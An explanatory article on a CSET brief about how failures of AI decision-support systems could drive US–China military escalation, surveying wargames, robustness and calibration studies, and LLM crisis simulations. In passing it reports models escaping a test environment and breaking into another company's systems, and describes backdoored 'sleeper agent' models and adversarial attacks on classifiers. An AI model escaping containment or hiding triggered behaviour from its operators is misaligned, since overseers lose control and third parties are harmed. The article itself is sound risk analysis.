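# Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage: the CSET report on AI failures and US–China escalation

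## The report and its central dilemma

*Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* is a 2023 policy brief by Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research institute at Georgetown University. It examines what could happen when artificial intelligence (AI) that leaders use to make decisions fails during a crisis or war. An AI failure here is any output or behaviour that the system's users did not intend, whether the cause is error, misuse or attack. Hoffman and Kim take the United States and China as their main case. They trace three routes from AI failure to escalation, meaning a rise in the intensity or scope of a crisis or conflict, and recommend precautions for militaries and assurances between states.

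Hoffman and Kim both worked on CSET's CyberAI project. Hoffman was a research fellow who, according to CSET, had earlier studied cyber strategy and the overlap between nuclear weapons and cybersecurity at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and later held a fellowship at the US State Department. Kim was a semester research analyst who had concentrated on US foreign policy in the Asia-Pacific, and whose CSET profile also lists work on AI in Indonesia and Singapore. The cybersecurity background shows in the report's argument, which treats an AI system as something an opponent will try to break into. This account of the argument follows CSET's published executive summary and the one-page *Summary of “Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage”*.

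### Decision advantage and decision support systems

Decision advantage is the ability to understand a situation and decide better and faster than an opponent. Officers often describe it using US Air Force colonel John Boyd's loop, in which a combatant observes, orients, decides and acts, then begins again. AI enters the loop mostly through decision support systems, which are software that gathers or analyses information, or suggests actions, for a human who decides.

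*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of such software. It takes in many kinds of data, generates findings suited to each user's role, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps in carrying out a decision, gives everyone a common body of information, and connects directly to existing systems. A logistics planner might receive a list of units about to run short of ammunition, and a senior commander a notice of unusual enemy behaviour with suggestions for deterring it. Such a notice can affect how leaders judge an adversary, which is where Hoffman and Kim see the danger.

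The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. With it, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025. By early 2026, every US combatant command held licences for it.

Chinese strategists want much the same thing. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The requests range from targeting aids to tools that would forecast political tension and social unrest from news and social media. Speed is part of the appeal, but the PLA has the added motive of compensating for its own officers' decision-making skills, which it distrusts. The requests are good evidence of what the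 PLA wants but not of what it has, since they exclude anything classified, many describe small trial projects of three to six months, and none records whether a vendor delivered something that worked.

### The uncertainty dilemma

According to Hoffman and Kim, leaders turn to AI to reduce uncertainty about what is happening on the battlefield, what their adversaries intend and can do, and whether their own side could withstand an attack. Machine learning, the technique behind most of these systems, makes predictions from patterns in data, and there is always some chance that it will behave unexpectedly. Engineers can try to make it more robust, meaning more dependable when conditions change or when someone tries to deceive it, but the methods tend to reduce performance or to ease one problem while worsening another. A leader who relies on AI to reduce uncertainty about the war therefore takes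 on new uncertainty about how likely the AI is to fail and what would follow if it did.

CSET's executive summary calls this a "core dilemma", which is a little strong. A true dilemma leaves no acceptable option, but Hoffman and Kim recommend that militaries balance the trade-offs deliberately, which makes sense only if some uses of AI are worth their risks. The conclusion is also narrower than it may look. It is only that AI adds a source of uncertainty. Whether total uncertainty goes up depends on how much of the old uncertainty the AI removes, which the premises don't establish.

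### The price of robustness

The claim about robustness goes back to Hoffman's earlier work on computer security, *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (2021), which illustrates it with an image classifier that learns to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow, because the wolves in its training pictures mostly stand in snow. The rule works well enough on such pictures, but an attacker can make the classifier mistake a husky for a wolf by adding a snow-like pattern. Developers can train the classifier to ignore snow, but it then does worse on ordinary pictures because it can no longer use a helpful clue.

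This hardly matters when a system is identifying a husky, but Hoffman's more troubling case is a system that has to predict an adversary's behaviour. Training a detector to catch disguised malicious traffic can make it worse at catching undisguised malicious traffic, so the defender has to choose which threat to detect better. A system that watches for preparations to attack would probably force the same choice, because an opponent has every reason to hide real preparations and perhaps to fake others.

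Later measurements support the premise, at least for images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary image classifiers with 186 that had been hardened through adversarial training, which adds deceptive examples to the training data. On unaltered pictures, the hardened models scored on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower than ordinary models of the same or a closely related design, depending on the test. They also remained vulnerable to attack. On ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, they classified about 73 percent of pictures correctly on average, but only about 47 percent once attack software had altered them. Bunzel also found that the gap between hardened and ordinary models had narrowed over the years, and that in two cases a hardened model beat its ordinary counterpart, by about 0.4 points each. The trade-off is therefore a strong tendency rather than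 a law, which is also how the executive summary describes it.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of methods for defending the systems behind chatbots, describes the same loss of accuracy. It also reports that a defence against one class of attacks sometimes increases vulnerability to others.

### Do more capable models weaken the argument?

AI models have improved enormously since 2023, so they fail less often on any given task. The premise that they can fail unexpectedly still holds, because only a perfect system would refute it. A more useful test is whether failures have become easier to foresee.

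*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. Besides accuracy, it measured whether a model gives the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with harmless changes such as a reworded instruction, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much damage its failures do. Large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Two systems with the same accuracy can differ in how much checking they require. Suppose each fails on one task in ten. If one always fails on the same recognisable kind of task, staff can do those tasks themselves, but if the other fails at random, they must check everything or risk missing errors. The tests excluded deliberate attacks, so a system facing a hostile intelligence service would presumably do worse.

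Much of the difficulty would go away if models could flag their own likely errors, but at present they do this badly. The audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six laboratories to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 came with a confidence of 80 or more and only 15 with a confidence below 50. No model declined to answer, although the scoring gave them no reason to.

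Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a leading model estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open research problems in mathematics, and then try. Its estimates averaged 62 percent, which would mean about 54 solutions, but it resolved nine. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.351. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50 percent for every problem would have scored 0.25. The estimates were still somewhat informative, because the model rated a problem it resolved higher than one it did not in about 71 percent of such pairs. Resolving nine open problems is also a remarkable result in itself.

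*ConfidenceBench* (2026), however, tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that two of them matched confidence to accuracy better than the human tester did. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones, so a military cannot assume that the latest model will give reliable confidence figures. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco similarly write that developers of military systems generally lack tools to detect many kinds of AI failure automatically, and that the confidence estimates classifiers supply are often dubious.

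All of these tests used tasks with checkable answers, which are rare in war. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings unlike their training data, that combat data is scarce, and that no amount of computing can remove uncertainty about questions such as what the enemy will do. Chinese researchers share these concerns. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, finds that they count bias, poor reliability and untrustworthy data among the main obstacles, and that they hope simulations will supply training data for an eventual AI "command brain" because the PLA lacks experience of war.

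### Known and unknown error rates

This scarcity of cases gives Hoffman and Kim's argument most of its force, because it separates an error rate that users know from one that they do not. An invented example makes the difference plain. Suppose that before any warning there is a 1 percent chance that an attack is under way, and that an AI warning system never misses a real attack but raises a false alarm at some rate *f* when there is none. After an alarm, the probability of a real attack is

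0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × *f*).

If testing has established that the false-alarm rate *f* is 1 percent, the chance that an alarm is real is about 50 percent. That is uncomfortable, but a leader can plan around it. If *f* could be anything from 0.1 to 10 percent, the chance could be anywhere from 91 percent down to 9 percent, and the same alarm might justify dispersing the bomber fleet or just having a technician check the system.

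A leader who has some basis for averaging over the possible values of *f* can use that average in the same calculation for a single alarm, but this method fails when alarms repeat. If false alarms are independent and *f* is 1 percent, three alarms in a row make an attack almost certain. Suppose instead that there is a 1 percent chance that a hidden fault or an intruder makes the system sound every time. The false alarm rate for a single alarm is still 1 percent, but after three alarms the probability of an attack is about 50 percent, the same as after one. A leader cannot determine which of these situations applies from an average error rate measured in peacetime testing.

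### The comparison with human staff

Human staffs also make mistakes, sometimes grave ones. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and a US airstrike hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe headquarters that still move data by hand between spreadsheets and slides, and they insist that planners weigh the risks of AI against those of the current process. If an AI system errs less than the people and software it replaces, adopting it reduces a leader's overall uncertainty. Hoffman and Kim's conclusion is then true only in the literal sense that some of the remaining uncertainty comes from a new source.

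This reply seems right for a task like ammunition resupply, where a headquarters can count the errors before and after it adopts the software. It is much weaker for judgements about an adversary's intentions, because neither the analysts nor the software have a track record long enough to compare. Even if the software makes fewer errors on average, they may be harder to catch. Analysts in different headquarters will often make different mistakes, which gives someone a chance to notice, but thousands of users who share one system may all be misled in the same way at once. Hoffman pointed out in 2021 that an input that deceives one model will often deceive others trained for the same task, so even a second AI system may be a poor check on the first.

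The comparison should also be between staff alone and staff with AI, since a human still decides. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public in an experiment on identifying aircraft. Algorithm aversion, the reluctance to take a machine's advice, was almost equally common in the two groups, at 44.4 and 45.1 percent. So even when a system is more accurate than its users, their decisions may not improve as much as its accuracy would allow. Users may equally trust the system too much. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco fear that officers will stop cross-checking information because they assume the software has already done it.

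### The Carnegie exercise

An exercise at the Carnegie Endowment provides some evidence on how advisers might handle such doubts in a crisis. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) devised a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan, and brought together technology and regional experts to work through it. They wanted to know how AI would affect the speed of decisions, misperception, groupthink and the balance of power between government agencies. At one point they offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences.

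The experts immediately asked about the system. They wanted to understand the reasons for its recommendation before trusting it at all, and to compare its advice with that of the human specialists in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow decisions down because it adds another source of advice to weigh. This is an example of the new uncertainty that Hoffman and Kim describe. Their summaries do not spell out that careful questioning, while it protects against a bad recommendation, uses up the time the system was supposed to save. Such questioning may not always happen. One participant likened having an AI at the table to having Henry Kissinger there, and Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that under time pressure a group with too much faith in the system could simply converge on its recommendation.

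A single exercise can show that a reaction is possible and suggest why it happens, but not how common it would be. Chivvis and Kavanagh do not report the number of participants or any comparison group that faced the same blockade without an AI adviser. The participants were experts with time to talk, not a president and cabinet with ships already at sea. The assistant was also imaginary, so they had not seen months of good results from it. Leaders who had used a system daily might ask far fewer questions.

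The exercise also revealed a problem outside the dilemma as Hoffman and Kim state it, one that a US president would face even after refusing all AI advice. Chivvis and Kavanagh asked the group to suppose that China had embedded an AI system deep in its own decision-making and removed the human. The experts then found Chinese intentions very hard to read, because they could not tell whether a person or a machine had chosen each move, or whether an aggressive manoeuvre was policy or a malfunction.

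## Three ways an AI failure could lead to escalation

Hoffman and Kim link AI failures to accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation. The terms come from older work on limited war. In *Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND Corporation study, Morgan and colleagues (2008) count a rise in a conflict's intensity or scope as escalation only if it crosses a threshold that at least one side considers significant. Because thresholds exist in people's minds, a state can cross one without noticing. NATO planners chose cruise missiles for purely practical reasons in the 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, but Serbian leaders saw the first use of them as a major escalation.

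The three kinds of escalation differ in how much leaders intend. In deliberate escalation, leaders choose to cross a threshold because they expect to be better off, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. In inadvertent escalation, they choose an act but do not expect its escalatory effect. In 1950 the United States did not realise how likely China was to enter the Korean War if UN forces kept advancing north, and China entered it. In accidental escalation, no leader intends even the event that starts it. *Time to Act* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes an event that could have started such an escalation. In March 2022 an Indian missile landed in Pakistan, in what India described as an accident. People feared that Pakistan would respond in kind, but it did not.

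Each kind of escalation needs a different remedy. Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but as Morgan and colleagues point out, they cannot deter leaders who do not know that they are escalating. Those leaders need to understand their opponent better. Reducing the risk from accidents requires safer equipment and a way to convince the other side that what happened was an accident.

Real crises often mix the categories. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, describes a state that deliberately uses nuclear weapons because of a false alarm. The two sides in a crisis can also escalate in different ways. In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen argued that NATO attacks on Soviet radars and missile submarines during a conventional war might make Soviet leaders fear a disarming nuclear strike and use their own nuclear weapons while they still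 could. NATO's escalation would then be inadvertent and the Soviet Union's deliberate.

### Accidental escalation: an attack with wider effects than planned

Hoffman and Kim's accidental route to escalation begins with an offensive operation that uses AI or interferes with an adversary's AI. Suppose a state wants only to disrupt the software its opponent uses to track ships. The software, or something connected to it, fails in a way the attacker did not foresee, and the failure spreads. The opponent doesn't know the attack was meant to be limited, and retaliates for what looks like a much larger one. Morgan and colleagues would probably call some of these cases inadvertent, since they use that word for acts whose second- or third-order consequences the actor misjudged, but the cases are accidental in the sense that nobody chose the failure that did the harm.

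The idea has a precedent in the study of cyber operations. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment warns that malicious software could accidentally spread from systems that support conventional operations to systems connected with nuclear weapons. A state could also mistake spying for an attack, or blame its opponent for something a third party did.

Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council report, uses interviews, a closed workshop in Washington and future scenarios to examine how adversaries might attack military AI. Kunertova concludes that AI adds no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability to those of existing computer networks, but that the consequences grow once commanders depend on it. The experts expected adversaries to blind sensors, spread misleading information, damage undersea cables and spy on suppliers. They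 judged people to be the most vulnerable part of military AI systems, ahead of data, algorithms and computing hardware. Cables and sensors usually serve many users, so an attacker who damages them cannot easily limit the effects to one military system.

Kunertova also notes that complex AI makes foreign interference hard to distinguish from an ordinary malfunction. A government may blame an enemy for its own software fault, or mistake a real attack for a fault and not retaliate. AI used in an operation may also exceed its instructions. According to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems without human direction.

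There is some reason to doubt the last step, from damage to retaliation. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. American leaders did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis. Participants in Kunertova's workshop, who considered a hypothetical AI-enabled drone attack on the Baltic region, preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to heavier responses. They thought the target, the physical damage and the casualties would matter more than whether the attacker had used AI.

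This makes it unlikely that a failure confined to software would start a war. Hoffman and Kim also consider failures during a war already under way, where history gives less reason for reassurance because leaders who are already fighting have fewer reasons to avoid escalating further. American leaders in 1962 also knew what had happened to their aircraft, which put them in a better position than a government whose warning network has just failed for unknown reasons.

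### Inadvertent escalation: bad information

In the inadvertent route, an AI system gives leaders bad information because it is insecure, inadequately trained or applied to the wrong kind of problem. For example, a model might estimate how close a rival will let foreign warships come to its coast. Its training data come from quiet years, when the rival tolerated close approaches. Staff include the estimate in a briefing, and leaders send a patrol they consider routine. The rival, which is expecting an invasion, mistakes the patrol for the start of an attack and fires.

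Each of the three faults could produce such an estimate. An adversary could feed false data to an insecure system. The scarcity of combat data is a particular problem for nuclear warning, and Horowitz (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers would have to train a system on simulated attacks. A system could also be given the wrong kind of problem, such as judging an adversary's intent, which is Hoffman and Kim's example and which they would leave to human judgement. Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance* adds natural distortion of a signal as another cause, which can occur without an enemy or a badly built model.

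Engineers cannot find all these faults by inspection. CNAS (2026) explains that a neural network's behaviour depends on how as many as trillions of numbers set during training interact, so nobody can read the code to predict what the system will do. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists failures that experimenters have observed in advanced models and warns that in military use they could lead to recommendations that cause unintended escalation. These are mostly laboratory results, and it is an inference that the same failures would occur in a real headquarters.

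People must also believe the output. In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system, which did not use machine learning, reported an American nuclear attack, but the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction and told his superiors so. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust a more impressive machine, a tendency known as automation bias. He cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when fully accurate instruments contradicted it.

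If Petrov's superiors had launched missiles, they would have escalated deliberately because of a false belief. Hoffman and Kim's label fits better when the error is about how the opponent will react, as with the patrol.

### A warning system in peace and in crisis

How much an alarm should worry a leader depends on how likely an attack was to begin with. The following figures are an illustration, not Hoffman and Kim's. Suppose a warning system detects 95 percent of attacks, and gives a false alarm 2 percent of the time when there is no attack. In peacetime the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000. In a crisis it is 20 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives these results:

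| Situation | Chance before any signal | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, system sound | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.005% |
| Crisis, system sound | 20% | 92% | 1.3% |
| Crisis, system's signals tell nothing | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In peacetime about 95 percent of alarms are false, so an officer who doubts one is usually right. False alarms are most dangerous in a crisis, because leaders who are already afraid find them very convincing even though the system is no more accurate than before.

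Silence matters just as much. In the crisis it lowers the chance of an attack from 20 percent to

0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.98) = 1.3 percent.

Now suppose technicians discover that an intruder has compromised the system, by secretly gaining access to it or tampering with it, and that its silence is therefore not evidence either way. The chance goes back to 20 percent, about 16 times as high as before the discovery, although the enemy's forces have not moved.

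Suspicion alone has a smaller effect. If leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that someone has silenced the system, and that this chance is the same whether or not an attack is coming, they would put the chance of attack at 12 percent when the system is silent. If they think the chance of silencing is 10 percent, they would put the chance of attack at 3.6 percent.

Finding that a rival has tampered with a warning system may also be evidence that the rival plans to attack. If a state that plans to attack is three times as likely to tamper as one that does not, the discovery raises the chance of a planned attack from 20 to about 43 percent. But if rivals routinely break into each other's warning systems, finding an intruder is only weak evidence of a planned attack.

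### Deliberate escalation: the discovery of a compromise

In Hoffman and Kim's deliberate route to escalation, leaders learn that an adversary has had access to an AI system, and they cannot quickly establish how extensive the damage is. They begin to doubt that important forces would work when needed or survive an attack. If war already looks imminent, they may decide to strike before they lose the ability to do so.

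CSET's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* suggests that a victim may find an intrusion more threatening if it could reveal how to defeat defences based on machine learning, even if the intruder wanted only information. Johnson describes a related paradox, in which a military's heavy dependence on one resource gives both sides a reason to strike first, the enemy to destroy the resource and the owner to use it before it is lost. Centralisation makes this worse. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) argues that highly centralised information-processing or command nodes make a network efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A single AI platform shared by many headquarters would seem to have the same weakness, because one compromise would cast doubt on every headquarters that uses it.

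Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* points out that cyber operations against nuclear command systems give states reasons to misrepresent the balance of power. An attacker who announced the compromise would let the victim repair it, so the attacker has reason to keep it secret. The victim may then enter a crisis believing itself stronger than it is, and learn otherwise only during the crisis.

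But a higher chance of being attacked is not by itself a reason to strike. Let *p* be the chance that an attack is coming, *B* the loss that a first strike would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of a needless war if it is not. Striking reduces the expected loss only if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

At 1.3 percent, *B* would have to be about 78 times as large as *C*, and at 20 percent, still more than four times as large. The discovery makes this condition much easier to meet, but it remains hard to meet, at least for a nuclear strike. A smaller step, such as jamming a satellite, does less harm if the fear proves false, so the same discovery could more easily lead leaders to take it.

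The compromise also changes *B*. Leaders who fear that their missiles will soon be useless gain more by firing them now, but if the intruder can already disrupt the missiles, a first strike may fail too. The compromise is therefore most likely to lead to escalation when forces are still usable and their owner expects to lose them soon. Even then, leaders could instead disperse their forces or consult another sensor, which would usually be less damaging than starting a war.

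*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the largest relevant experiment, a 580-player wargame about cyber operations and nuclear weapons. In the game, uncertainty and fear about cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive for pre-emption. The game concerned cyber vulnerabilities in general rather than a compromised AI system, and it does not show whether similar fears would lead to conventional escalation.

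### The CSIS crisis simulations

Another set of games did find conventional escalation. In *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two tabletop exercises it held in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They led Green State, whose ally had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and could retaliate after a first strike.

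The organisers randomly assigned players to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except for the intelligence on Purple's AI. Only one group knew how capable the AI was. Purple then followed a script over three rounds, beginning with a standoff, moving to limited missile strikes that killed four of Green's military advisers, and ending with attacks on Green's satellites, early-warning radars and air bases, along with a threat to use nuclear weapons.

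On most measures the groups did not differ significantly. In the first round they chose similar mixes of diplomatic, economic, informational and military responses, with about the same overall severity. Later they gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk and did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack. They differed in the third round, when the players who lacked information about Purple's AI chose stronger conventional attacks. These players hoped to end the war by hitting hard, and meant the extra force to make up for what they did not know. The informed players preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out of the war.

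This is most relevant to the deliberate route, because the players knowingly used more force in response to uncertainty about AI. But it tests only part of that route, because they were uncertain about the rival's AI and never discovered a compromise in their own.

The finding is also fragile, because only one of the six main comparisons CSIS reports between the groups was significant. Even if there were no real differences, six independent tests at the 5 percent level would have about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. The players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so their choices were not fully independent. CSIS calls for more observations and more players from outside the United States, which matters for any conclusion about how Chinese leaders would behave.

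The discussions are useful for the other two routes. Some players feared that if they cut Purple's communications, its AI would keep working from old information and give its leaders even worse advice. Others noted that the data centres behind military AI often share sites with civilian energy and telecommunications, so an attack on them could kill civilians. Both are plausible ways for a limited operation to have effects that nobody wanted. Players also worried that Purple's automated warning system might misread extra surveillance flights. They took some comfort from the rarity of wars, which should make a model trained on past events unlikely to predict one. However, this would also make the model slow to recognise a real attack.

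### Caution and the ability to retaliate

Horowitz raises two objections to all this reasoning. The first is that the risks of AI may make leaders more cautious. Militaries want their systems to work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control over powerful weapons. An AI system that detects a launch sooner could also give leaders more time to think. But Horowitz expects caution to vary, because users tend to trust a new technology too much at first and then too little, before experience brings their trust into line with its performance. Distrust is also dangerous, since a leader may ignore a system that has correctly identified a false alarm.

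The other objection concerns second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The more confident a state is in that ability, the less reason it has to accept dangerous uses of AI for the sake of speed. Such a state also gains little by striking first, so *B* in the formula above is small. AI-assisted surveillance might weaken this confidence by finding hidden missiles, but Horowitz thinks that would be difficult. An attacker would have to track many mobile launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and underwater drones lack the power and communications to follow submarines easily. Horowitz acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the dispute.

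Secure retaliation is a strong argument against a nuclear first strike by either the United States or China, but a much weaker one against conventional escalation. The CSIS players could retaliate with nuclear weapons too, and those who knew least about their rival's AI still chose heavier conventional attacks. Horowitz adds that even a purely conventional war could endanger nuclear forces if they share command systems with conventional forces.

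Despite these objections, the deliberate route could still lead to escalation, but only if the discovery came during a crisis and there was no trusted backup to restore confidence. Leaders would also have to believe that waiting would leave them worse off than striking, and that their forces could still carry out the strike. These conditions are hard to meet, though much easier for a conventional attack on satellites or command posts than for a nuclear one.

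Accidental escalation requires an attacker to underestimate how far the effects of its attack will spread. That is easy to imagine, because no attacker sees the whole of a rival's network. The damage must then kill people or reach something the victim considers vital, and the victim must respond before finding out what happened. A victim confident in its ability to retaliate would have time to investigate first.

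The inadvertent route requires the fewest conditions. Leaders do not have to trust AI, or even know that it contributed to their briefing, because headquarters increasingly merge its output with other information. The error only has to concern something nobody can check in time and lead to a move that seems harmless to them. Caution about AI will not stop leaders if they do not know they are relying on it, and a secure nuclear force makes little difference if they see no danger in what they are doing.

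## Safeguards inside a military

Hoffman and Kim recommend that militaries limit AI's role in decision-making rather than exclude it. In CSET's executive summary, they say a military should set requirements for each system according to its mission, restrict the questions it gives to AI, and involve senior leaders in developing and testing the systems they will rely on. The requirements should catch systems that are insecure or badly trained. Restricting the questions addresses the use of AI on the wrong kind of problem, and educating leaders gives them a chance to notice the failures that remain.

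These measures mostly address bad information, which can lead to inadvertent escalation. They do much less to prevent accidental escalation, because a military cannot learn from its own tests how a rival's networks are connected or how far an attack on them would spread. For that problem, Hoffman and Kim rely on restraint between states.

### Requirements for each mission

The executive summary gives two examples of requirements: a confidence metric, and a safeguard that detects compromise or emergent properties, which are behaviours of the finished system that nobody designed.

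A confidence metric is well calibrated if about 90 percent of the outputs it marks 90 percent are right. Developers can check this only on the cases they have. Suppose that software judges whether a column of vehicles is preparing to attack, and that half the columns in its test data were doing so. A score of 90 percent then means that the evidence is nine times as likely if the column is preparing to attack as if it is not. If only one in 20 of the columns encountered in service is preparing to attack, the same evidence puts the chance at 9 / (9 + 19), or about 32 percent, but the software still reports 90 percent.

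Staff who know both rates can correct for this, but not for an enemy who has started sending out decoy columns, because the decoys also change the strength of the evidence by an amount nobody has measured. If that strength fell from 9:1 to 2:1, the chance would be under 10 percent. So a confidence score is not trustworthy outside the conditions in which it was checked.

CSET's 2025 brief on decision support systems gives civilian examples of the same problem. Models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Users cannot always tell when a system is getting worse, so the brief recommends testing under different operational conditions to show where it works well and where it doesn't. That seems a more useful requirement than the score alone, because a headquarters would then know when to stop trusting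 the score.

Detecting a compromised model is even harder. IAPS describes "sleeper agents", models that have been tampered with to behave normally in tests and act against their operators only when a particular trigger appears. Research suggests this behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including deliberate attempts to provoke it.

Better detection also complicates Hoffman and Kim's argument, because their deliberate route to escalation begins when leaders discover a compromise, and a detector makes discovery more likely. In peacetime this is good, because technicians have time to repair the system. During a crisis, a detector could cause the shock that the report warns about, and a false alarm might be nearly as frightening as a true one. The detection requirement therefore makes sense only alongside a requirement for a backup that does not share the suspect system's data or software.

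### Where a narrow question ends

Hoffman and Kim would give AI narrow questions it is well suited to, leave problems such as interpreting an adversary's intent to people, and consider ruling AI out of some areas altogether. CSET's 2025 brief offers a way to tell these two kinds of problem apart. Predicting where a ballistic missile will land depends on well-understood physical laws, whereas predicting an uprising or an attack depends on human choices, which analysts can observe only indirectly and for which few past cases exist.

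Many military questions fall between narrow tasks and judgements of intent. Software might count the fuel trucks near a border, then report that the number is unusual, then estimate that a division will cross by Friday. Counting trucks is a narrow task. The estimate about Friday is a judgement of intent, even though it looks like a forecast of movement. The division's government may not have given the order to cross, and it would move the same trucks if it were bluffing.

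One solution would be to have the software calculate the earliest time the division could cross, rather than the probability that it will. That time depends largely on roads, fuel and distance. But even the earlier steps can mislead. Somebody has to choose what counts as a normal number of trucks before a number can be called unusual, and a leader who receives only the unusual reports will get a more alarming picture than one who sees everything.

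The time available to commanders may matter more than how the question is worded. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, imagines a system that warns of Chinese paratroopers heading for Taiwan and proposes several defensive options. With only minutes to respond, commanders could not verify the warning and might depend entirely on the software. RSIS (2026), an international studies school in Singapore, cautions that faster warnings may leave less time for interpretation and consultation. A rule that leaves judgements about intent to humans therefore achieves little unless commanders also set aside time to make them.

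People misread intentions too, as American leaders did in Korea in 1950. The only reasons to leave judgments about intent to people are that experienced analysts can draw on broad knowledge of the context when data are scarce, and that a number that looks certain may discourage them from using that knowledge. China may not accept even these reasons, since the PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues studied show an interest in using AI for strategic decisions.

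### Language models in a simulated crisis

Some researchers think limits of this kind are premature, at least for large language models. Earlier simulations by Rivera and colleagues found such models prone to sudden escalation, including nuclear escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of that work in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* to see whether users without technical training could reduce the escalation.

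Elbaum and Panter had one small model, Mistral-7B, play eight fictional nations over 14 simulated days. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The game began without an invasion or cyberattack. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and added short instructions to the prompt. One instruction was to think about balancing objectives against the risk of an unwanted response, and another was to think about de-escalation. They ran each version ten times.

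| Version | Average escalation score | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to balance objectives and risk | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Adding a summary of research on escalation lowered the average by only 8 percent. Tension still rose over the 14 days in every version, but the lowest temperature and the de-escalation instruction each left the final day's score about 40 percent below the baseline.

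The nations took about six nuclear actions in total across the ten baseline runs, and none across the ten runs with the de-escalation instruction. This is encouraging, but ten runs without a nuclear action are statistically compatible with one occurring in as many as a quarter of future runs.

Elbaum and Panter expected their model to be a hard test because it was small and had little safety training. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other models and that the scoring ignored whether the nations achieved their aims. The second limit is serious for a military because a model that recommended giving in to every threat would score very well, even though its advice might invite more threats. Lowering the temperature also makes output more predictable without making it better, so a model whose most likely answer was to attack would recommend attacking more consistently.

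Adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 cut the score by more than half, which is a little unsettling. If a military uses such a model to suggest actions, whoever writes the prompt strongly influences the advice, and the leader who receives it may never see the prompt. This supports Hoffman and Kim's call to fix requirements in advance for each mission, but it does not show that a language model can safely judge what an adversary will do.

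### The West Point experiment

The best evidence on whether military training helps people use AI advice sensibly comes from the aircraft experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?*, which Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin ran at West Point in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the experiment. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had some university education and had taken part in a nine-country survey in 2022.

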